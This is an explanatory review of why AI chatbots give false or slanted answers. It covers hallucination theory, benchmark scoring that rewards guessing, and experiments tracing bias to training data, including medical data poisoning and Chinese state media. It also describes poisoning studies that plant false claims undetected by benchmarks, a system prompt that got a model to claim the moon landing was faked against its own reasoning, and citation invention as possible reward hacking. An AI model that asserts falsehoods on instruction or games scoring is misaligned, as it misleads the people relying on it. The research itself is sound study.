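# Bias and error in AI systems as sources of knowledge, and their effect on public trust in truth

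## How an AI system comes to answer a question, and what it means to rely on it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each is built on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can produce likely text of its own. People now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a search engine, an encyclopedia or a knowledgeable friend, about facts and sometimes about right and wrong. Many of the answers are good, but some are false or favor one side of a dispute, and these tend to read much like the good ones. Researchers in computer science, psychology, communication and philosophy study what causes these errors and biases, how common they are, and how relying on the answers affects people.

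In late May 2025, journalists asked several chatbots "Who is the Pope?" as part of a test of AI answers about the news by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Pope Francis had died on April 21, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reproduces answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini that all name Francis as the current pope. Copilot's answer also gives the date of his death.

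### From training text to finished answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a very large body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists those models' training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. For another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports collecting web data from March 2024 to July 2026.

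This procedure rewards matching the training text, whether or not the text is true. An AI system can therefore give false answers because the text was wrong when written or because it has since become outdated. Twelve years of text name Francis as pope, for example, and the training data stop at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff (June 2026 for Fable 5.1). Answers can also be biased because some countries, languages and opinions fill far more of the web than others.

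A pretrained model continues text, and it needs post-training to answer questions reliably. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an unusually open model, describes one common order, in which fine-tuning on examples is followed by preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes similar steps for an earlier model in the family. That model's developers trained it first on prompts paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and finally with a fixed rule that checks the output automatically. The automatic check works where a rule can determine whether an answer is correct, as in school mathematics. Most questions about history, medicine or politics have no such rule, so the model learns from the judgments of people or programs about which answer is better. If those judges favor confident answers, or answers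 that agree with them, the model will drift toward both. Agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

Developers do not fully control what this stage teaches. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, the company concedes that training can inadvertently teach them something else. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of six small open models before and after post-training, also reports that the training changes how models turn the information they represent into output. A model could therefore contain the right information and still output the wrong sentence.

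The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the operator (the company offering the chatbot) gives the model before the user writes anything. The operator can use it to set a tone, supply today's date or rule out topics, but also to tell the model directly to give false or slanted answers. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. It promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover other companies using the same models. Anthropic tested for roughly this weakness by recording what a model states without pressure, then checking whether a system prompt or a user could get it to state the opposite. It found Mythos 5.1 easier to sway than most of its recent predecessors. With the right system prompt, the model wrote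 that the moon landing was faked, even though its written reasoning had marked the claim as false.

Many chatbots then fetch web pages or documents to draw on in their answers, a step called retrieval. Retrieval often helps with questions like the one about the Pope, but the fetched page may be old, irrelevant or a joke. Copilot's source for a claim that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" was a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT's answer about the Pope linked to the Wikipedia page on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, apparently because the journalist had asked for Yle sources where possible. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a Google answer that presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The choice of sites also introduces bias at this step.

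The last step is the wording. The model produces its answer one token at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same question can yield different answers on different tries. Compressing several pages into a paragraph loses things. One ChatGPT answer had the French politician Jordan Bardella lacking "experience" where the source had suggested he lacked "preparation", a difference that matters if he is running for president. Caveats can go missing too. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, without web access, 1.5% with web access, and 1.0% in Google's AI summaries. Huang and colleagues conclude that hedging falls while confident language survives. Their own counts are less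 tidy: words of certainty fell as well, by 30% and 50%, only somewhat less than the hedges. (The Google comparison also involves a different model, so search can't take all the blame for it.)

Nobody can be sure from outside which step put Francis into those three answers. Outdated training text is the obvious possible cause, but Copilot's answer also contained the fact that should have corrected the error.

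### Scattered error and systematic bias

Suppose two sources each answer 100 questions about the records of two rival parties, and each gets 10 wrong. The first source's mistakes are random and equally likely to favor either party, while the second's all favor the same one. Both sources are 90% accurate, so an accuracy test cannot distinguish them.

Over many questions, random errors distort a reader's overall picture much less than slanted ones. Suppose two sources each get ten percent of their answers wrong. One source's errors favor either of two parties at random, while the other's always favor the same party. When the random source has made ten errors, the typical imbalance between the parties is about three (the square root of ten). Over 10,000 questions it makes about 1,000 errors with a typical imbalance of about 32, or a third of one percent of its answers. The slanted source makes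 1,000 errors for the same party, so its imbalance is still ten percent.

Second opinions are also less useful when the sources make the same mistakes. If three sources each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3 times in 100. If the three get the same questions wrong, perhaps because they learned the same bias from the same text, the majority is wrong 10 times in 100, and their agreement makes the mistake look better supported.

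Real systems show both error and bias, and an answer can be biased without containing a false statement. An answer that lists four true facts in favor of a policy and one against it may pass every fact-check and still be slanted toward the policy.

### Hallucination, confidence and trust

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. Shao distinguishes it from human misinformation because it can occur without anyone believing it or intending to deceive. The Pope answers fit this definition, though they would have been true in March. An invented quotation is a clearer example. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini put the phrase "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" in quotation marks and linked to a source that does not contain it.

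An AI system can sometimes abstain instead of giving a wrong answer, either by not answering or by saying "I don't know". Chatbots rarely abstained in the news test, refusing 17 of 3,113 questions. A model that answers less often also gives fewer correct answers, and test designers have to decide how much that loss should count. One scoring rule that Anthropic uses subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts an abstention as zero.

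A source can state how confident it is in an answer instead of withholding the answer or asserting it flatly. The source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. A calibrated source can be wrong quite often and still be useful, because its reader can see which answers to check.

Relying on an answer, as distinct from merely using it, means acting on it or believing it without checking. Trust is an attitude that usually leads people to rely on a source. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes this kind of trust as a readiness to accept information as true or as a guide to action. But someone in a hurry may rely on a summary at the top of a search page without trusting it much. A source is trustworthy if it deserves trust. *Architecting Trust in Artificial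 Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines trustworthiness as the capacity to serve as a reliable source of knowledge, and adds a moral side that includes honesty about the limits of what one knows.

Researchers measure trust in AI by asking people and its trustworthiness by examining its answers. Neither measurement can replace the other, and more trust is good only if the answers are reliable enough to justify it. In a test by the EBU and BBC, journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, while just over a third of UK adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

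Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to govern what they believe, including whom they trust and why. It can't mean working everything out alone. Marchal and colleagues start from the philosopher John Hardwig's point that no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone has to rely on others. A patient who takes a doctor's advice keeps her autonomy if she has some reason for choosing this doctor and would notice a reason to stop trusting them. The worry about chatbots is that such reasons become harder to find.

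### One answer in place of many sources

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list, usually with nine or ten results on the first page, each with a publisher and often an author and a date. The user compares them. In late May 2025, ten links about the Pope would mostly have concerned Leo, and an outdated page would have stood out. With a chatbot, the comparison is already done when the user sees the answer. Gutoreva and colleagues describe this as collapsing search, filtering, synthesis and presentation into a single interface, which leaves the user fewer chances to object.

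Google now shows AI-written answers even to people who never chose to use a chatbot. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of queries through Google in December 2025. An AI Overview, a machine-written summary above the ordinary results, appeared for 51.5% of a representative set of queries from real users. On average, the Overview and the ordinary results shared only 18% of their combined sources. Overviews were also less consistent than ordinary results when the researchers ran the same query twice. Many people stop at the summary. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared, and clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits.

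A ranked list of search results is not neutral, because people design how it is ordered and few readers look past the first page. Generated answers do not necessarily rest on poorer material. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) finds that ranked lists are more stable and show competing perspectives better, but that generative engines can combine a wider range of sources. A reader who relies on a generated answer instead of a ranked list mainly loses the chance to see where sources disagree.

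Like a chatbot's answer, an encyclopedia article is a single synthesized text. But every reader of an edition sees the same article, so many people could notice a mistake, and one correction fixes it for all later readers. A chatbot writes each answer anew for one person, and usually no one else sees it.

The closest comparison to an AI system is a human expert, since people can ask either one follow-up questions. Experts make mistakes and have biases, but they are also subject to peer review, professional incentives to tell the truth, and penalties for dishonesty, which Marchal and colleagues list. An expert who strays outside her field will often sound less sure or say that the subject is outside her field. A language model can be just as fluent on subjects where it is unreliable as on those where it is reliable, and Marchal and colleagues cite studies in which models misjudged the limits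 of their knowledge and expressed too much confidence.

### What "trust in truth" can mean

People who worry that AI will damage public trust in truth may mean any of three things. One is trust in particular sources, such as a newspaper, a health agency or ChatGPT. Trust in a source can fall for bad reasons, as when an AI summary garbles an article and readers blame the newspaper. It can also fall because the source has been getting things wrong, in which case lower trust is an improvement.

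Psychologists measure people's ability to tell true from false as discernment, which is how much more they believe true claims than false ones. Someone who believes 70% of the true claims in a test and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 40 points. Suppose a warning about AI fakes lowers those figures to 50% and 10%. The person's discernment is still 40 points, so the warning has made them believe less overall without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

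In its broadest sense, trust in truth is the belief that anyone can establish facts at all. The EBU (2025) meant something like this when it warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". An audit of chatbot answers cannot confirm that prediction. A person might lose faith in every chatbot and several newspapers but still be sure that somebody can find out who the Pope is.

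### Kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from different kinds of work. Mathematicians can prove that a model trained in a certain way must make some errors, but a given product may not meet the proof's assumptions. Researchers can identify the cause of a bias by varying the training data or the ratings and holding everything else fixed, though usually in models much smaller than the ones people use. Question sets and audits measure error rates for particular products on particular questions, and the results quickly go out of date. The Pope answers, for example, came from free versions available in mid-2025. An incident or a court case establishes that a harm occurred, but not how often such harm occurs.

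Philosophers can work out what would be lost if people relied on AI in a certain way, without knowing how many do. Experimenters who randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without can show that it changed a belief or a judgment, mostly over a short period. Surveys and usage records cover far more people, but researchers struggle to separate the effects of chatbots from whatever led people to use them. Formal models of whole populations are only as accurate as their assumptions about behavior. The most direct evidence about whether people believe that anyone can establish facts at all would be surveys that ask the public the same questions over many years, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

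## Mathematical arguments for why language models state falsehoods

A language model can produce false sentences even if it learned only from true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. They also argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages developers from fixing the problem later. (Three of the four worked at OpenAI.)

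Kalai and his co-authors begin by asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three tries it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Recognizing true sentences and writing them

If a program could write every true sentence and no false ones, anyone could test whether a sentence is true by checking whether the program would ever write it. So a program has to make mistakes when it writes about a subject where no good test is possible. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality.

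They start from a finite set of plausible strings of text, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". Every string is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid strings, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. They assume the training text contains no errors. The base model gives each string a probability, and err is the total probability it gives to errors.

Next comes a yes-or-no task called "Is it valid?" Half of the test strings come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random errors. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of test strings that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The result is

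err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

If the rule does no better than a coin flip, err_iiv is one half, and the model is wrong nearly all the time unless one of the last two terms is large. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings the rule counts as valid and the total probability of those same strings in the source of the training text.

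The proof covers the rule's two possible mistakes, accepting an error and rejecting a valid string. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the rule accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so an accepted error adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Now suppose the rejected valid strings make up 30% of the training source, which adds 15 points to err_iiv. The model must then put about 30% of its own probability, give or take δ, on rejected strings. No rejected string has a probability above 1/|E|, so the valid ones can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of that probability falls on errors.

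A model can avoid errors despite the bound by fitting its training text badly. If 10% of the text consists of "I don't know" and a model outputs nothing else, it never errs. The rule rejects the other 90% of the text, so err_iiv is 45%, but δ is 90%, and the bound drops to zero or below. Pretraining works against this solution because it optimizes the model's fit to the text. If a model gave the accepted strings too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve that fit. Measurements of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, are consistent with this, as it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

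### The birthday example

Suppose the training text gives birthdays 100 million times. Of these statements, 80 million are about a million well-known people, and the other 20 million are each about someone whose birthday never comes up again. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, is then 20%. (It is a share of statements and not of people. Here, 20 million of the 21 million people appear only once.)

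Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If that share is 20% for the birthday statements in a training text, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone the text has never covered. A base model that fits its source will produce birthdays for such people about as often. Because it has no information about their birthdays, a guess will be wrong 364 times in 365. The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even though every birthday in its training text was right.

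The guaranteed minimum error rate can be well below the singleton rate. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts three terms from the singleton rate: 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number N of training examples grows. The resulting minimum is about 18% minus δ with 100 million examples, but only about 8% minus δ with one million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. These results assume that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect a mismatch to raise the error rate, though someone who asks only about celebrities would presumably see fewer mistakes.

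The singleton rate explains some errors much better than others. Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But academic references also tend to appear in many places, such as journals, personal web pages and other papers' bibliographies, and models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the poor fit in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, published in *Nature*. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. This explanation is consistent with the general inequality, which covers any reason for misclassifying strings, but the singleton rate can't predict invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

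Language models can make errors even when they are not missing any facts. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models take in tokens, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Why guessing pays

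Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues' second argument is that most tests penalize this answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Of ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), they found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but probably less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

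Two OpenAI models from 2025 rank differently depending on whether wrong answers are penalized. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

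The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). A model that is right with probability p scores an average of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 40% sure loses 0.2. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure now averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, while one that is 95% sure averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

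In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple safeguard fares under different scoring rules. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, and abstain if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When each error lost a point, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

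Even when the question included the penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The experiment shows that ordinary scoring makes a useful fix look bad, but not that scoring caused these models to guess. The causal claim rests on the plausible assumption that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly for their leaderboard scores. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) addresses this gap, noting that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for answering, but don't separate them empirically or test the effect of changing anything inside a fixed model.

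Naboulsi compares requests for obscure but real sources with requests for sources that do not exist. If a model invents references only because it can't retrieve the real ones, it should do so about equally often in both cases, but if its training rewarded invention, it might treat the cases differently because the honest answer to each is different. The results do not prove that reward plays a role.

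### What the bound does not rule out

Most people never use a base model. The inequality limits how small err and δ can be together, but post-training can increase δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A model can still avoid errors on those questions by abstaining.

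The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for ChatGPT or any other finished product. Retrieval can supply facts missing from the training text, but a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. The bound also doesn't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Because the bound concerns only the amount of error, it can't explain why a model's mistakes might favor one political party.

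### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Other researchers do argue that no model can avoid hallucination, however it is trained. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents two such arguments from the theory of computation.

One mathematical argument uses diagonalization. It starts with two numbered lists, one of all possible question-answering programs and one of all possible questions. The true answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than program 1's output, the true answer to question 2 as something other than program 2's output, and so on, so every program is wrong at least once. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which a single set of true answers makes every program wrong on infinitely many questions.

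The other argument uses a real problem, deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop running. If a model answered correctly for all but finitely many programs, an engineer could add a list of corrections and get a program that is always right. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist, so any model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

Neither argument applies well to ordinary questions. In the diagonal argument, the "truth" is whatever contradicts the programs, and there's no reason to think that facts about birthdays or medicines behave like that. The argument about stopping allows only yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a model that can also output "I can't tell". Mohsin and colleagues reply, correctly, that users do ask such questions, for instance whether a loop in their code will end. But the proof only rules out a method that works for every loop, and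 many individual loops are easy to check.

Infinitely many errors may also be very rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired, even though the model still fails on infinitely many questions. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it results from the data or the training method, not from the limit established by the diagonal argument.

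The theorem assumes no pattern in the true answers, so a model can't infer an answer from similar questions. "Enough" data must therefore, in effect, cover nearly everything that people are likely to ask. For birthdays, the training text would have to include almost everyone's.

### Avoiding error at the cost of breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) introduces a trade-off between avoiding error and covering everything that is true, using the example of a model that makes no mistakes because it only ever outputs "I am a language model". The paper builds on a game devised by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. The game has a collection of candidate "languages", each an infinite set of strings that can stand for one possible list of all the truths. An opponent secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time. After each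 string, an algorithm must output a new string from the same language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm will eventually stop making mistakes. This surprised people in the field, because identifying the language the opponent picked is impossible for most collections. The algorithm avoids mistakes without identifying the language, but it does so by narrowing what it outputs.

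Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the opponent has revealed 12, 24 and 60. Every candidate that fits contains all the multiples of 12, so an algorithm can safely output 36 and 48. But if the opponent picked the multiples of 4, an algorithm that outputs only these safe numbers leaves out 4, 8 and 20. With these candidates, further examples eventually show which one the opponent picked. But Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most collections of candidates, no algorithm in a large class, which includes models that predict the next token, can both avoid errors and cover the whole language in the long run.

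*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable collection of languages, an algorithm can still cover half of the language and eventually stop making mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent's examples may use up the other half. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the algorithm sees false strings labeled as false. They suggest that feedback in post-training could play this role, though the theorem doesn't establish how much feedback a real model would need.

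### Whether unavoidable errors can be made rare

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that models hallucinate because they produce statements that are not in their training text. A model that gives any probability to such statements almost certainly gives some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most one in a thousand of the unseen statements can be true, then with 99% probability, at least 90% of the model's new output is false.

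That figure is so bleak because Das and Srivastava assume that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves a model no way to pick out the true ones. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training text. They note that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping a model from producing new statements.

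Under their assumption, more training data doesn't make new statements more reliable, but it can reduce how often a model needs to make them. Suzuki and colleagues can therefore also be right that enough data makes errors rare.

Panigrahi and colleagues modify Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game to let the algorithm keep making mistakes forever, as long as they are infrequent. For example, an algorithm that errs on turns 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops erring, but it makes only seven mistakes in the first million turns, and its error rate tends to zero. Under this rule, an algorithm can succeed on some collections that defeat every algorithm in the original game. Other collections have a minimum error rate, which can be any rate above zero, up to 100%, depending on the collection. In the worst collection, the opponent can keep an algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

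Every collection with a minimum error rate contains too many languages to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, so some of them can't be described by any computer program. For collections that can be listed this way, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result still applies and the mistakes eventually stop, but the theorem doesn't establish how many examples that takes.

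## Experiments that trace bias to training data and design choices

To learn which errors a model makes and whom they favor, researchers train two copies of a model that differ in one respect and compare the answers. Proofs about the number of errors can't show this. If the copies otherwise match, the difference in training must have caused the difference in the answers, except for some variation due to random choices in training. Outsiders can do this only with open models, which anyone can download and train further. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describe their training data only in outline, so applying the results to those products requires a further inference, which is much better supported in some cases than in others.

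### What a model picks up from false posts

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts blamed arsonists, and some falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3.5, on 100 passages about the fires, which made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training. One copy got the misleading posts, a second got corrected versions of them in the same positions, and a third got neutral background text. They did this three times with different random seeds, then asked each copy for 12 summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim.

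After the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, yet 13 of the 15 answers came from those ten. Public briefings included the claim most often, in seven of nine cases. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three runs gave 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, but neither comparison text produced more than one in any run.

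Many of these answers included the arrest story without the inflated number. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording led to arrest stories even when the posts contained the correct figure of 24. A fact-checker who searched the answers for "183" would therefore miss much of what the model had learned from the posts.

In a more artificial experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight open models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 for each country, and trained matched copies on the true versions. In a direct comparison of the two cities, the models trained on false statements rated the false capital as more probable at least 95.8% of the time. The same models were then tested in a guessing game, where a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to seven questions like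 "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, depending on the model, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained copies.

Models also made errors in the game that their answers to the direct question didn't predict. False training lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, from 88.1% to 61.7%, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 percentage points. In the rest of the added errors, it picked other cities, because a mixture of answers, some fitting Paris and some fitting Berlin, can point to Rome. After half the dose of false training, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on the direct test in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its answer switched from the true capital to the false one.

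### How little false text it takes

A single false story would make up far less than 1.76% of the text in a real pretraining run. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce medical errors than models trained on the original.

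The effect was modest. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as finding a 4.8% increase in harmful content when the planted text concerned vaccines. Carew, a physician who summarized the study for other clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning that if the misinformation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100. He also notes that the team used only one dataset. The claim in Tangermann's headline that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised" goes well beyond this result.

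More troubling, the corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on the medical benchmarks that developers routinely use, so those benchmarks would not reveal the corruption. Tian and Rizoiu found the same problem with MMLU, a broad exam of 14,042 questions. Training on false capitals lowered one model's score by 4.39 points, but training on true capitals lowered it nearly as much, a difference of only 0.31 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the additional training rather than from the false statements.

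Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's output instead, by comparing its medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. Their filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%, implying that about one alarm in five was false. Such a filter needs agreed facts to check against, which exist for many medical questions but few political ones.

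### State media in the training text

A training set can contain a government's point of view even if nobody planted it there. A state that controls its press fills the web with its own wording and removes its critics', and developers then collect what is left. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process in six linked studies published in *Nature*, five of them about China.

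The researchers began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts written by the government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name or institution. Among those about soccer and the weather, it was near the overall average.

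Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison somewhat overstates the result, because the 1.64% is based on copied wording and the Wikipedia share is based on a count of web addresses. When they searched for copied wording from Wikipedia as well, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

To test whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated articles, researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of those articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its output closely matched the last ten. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

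The ideal experiment would retrain a commercial model without the articles, but only its developer could do that. Waight and colleagues instead trained copies of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, on additional Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news about the same topics from the same period, and one on random Chinese web documents that did not match the state-coordinated articles. Each copy received up to 64,000 documents and then the same English post-training. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers and judged which were more favorable to the Chinese government.

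If the added text made no difference, each copy would win about half of these comparisons. The copy trained on scripts won almost 80% at the first measurement, after just 6,400 scripted articles. The other two copies also moved in the government's favor, but less. So Chinese text in general had some effect, and the government's scripts had a larger one than ordinary state-controlled news about similar events. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web text answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripts answered that China is a democracy.

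These percentages measure how often an answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was. The experiment probably also overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, because the model was trained on them last, and later text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. A repeat with a later model, Llama 3.1, made them more confident in it.

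The effect was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. The researchers could not change the training data of commercial models, but they could look for a similar difference between languages. If state media had shaped those models too, the same question about Chinese politics should get a more favorable answer in Chinese than in English.

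Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, all translated into a single language to hide which had been written in Chinese. For questions about Chinese politics, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When an AI judge replaced the assistants, it chose the Chinese answer 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party showed the same tilt.

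### From the open model to the commercial ones

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Waight and colleagues found the scripts directly in public training data and showed by experiment that such text can shift an open model's answers. They had to infer that commercial models trained on the scripts, but the completed phrases make that hard to doubt. It is less certain that the scripts cause the tilt in ChatGPT or Claude, because other explanations are possible. People writing in Chinese might be kinder to China even without a censor, and developers' post-training might work differently in Chinese than in English. A model might also give a friendlier answer because it predicts that someone writing in Chinese would like one.

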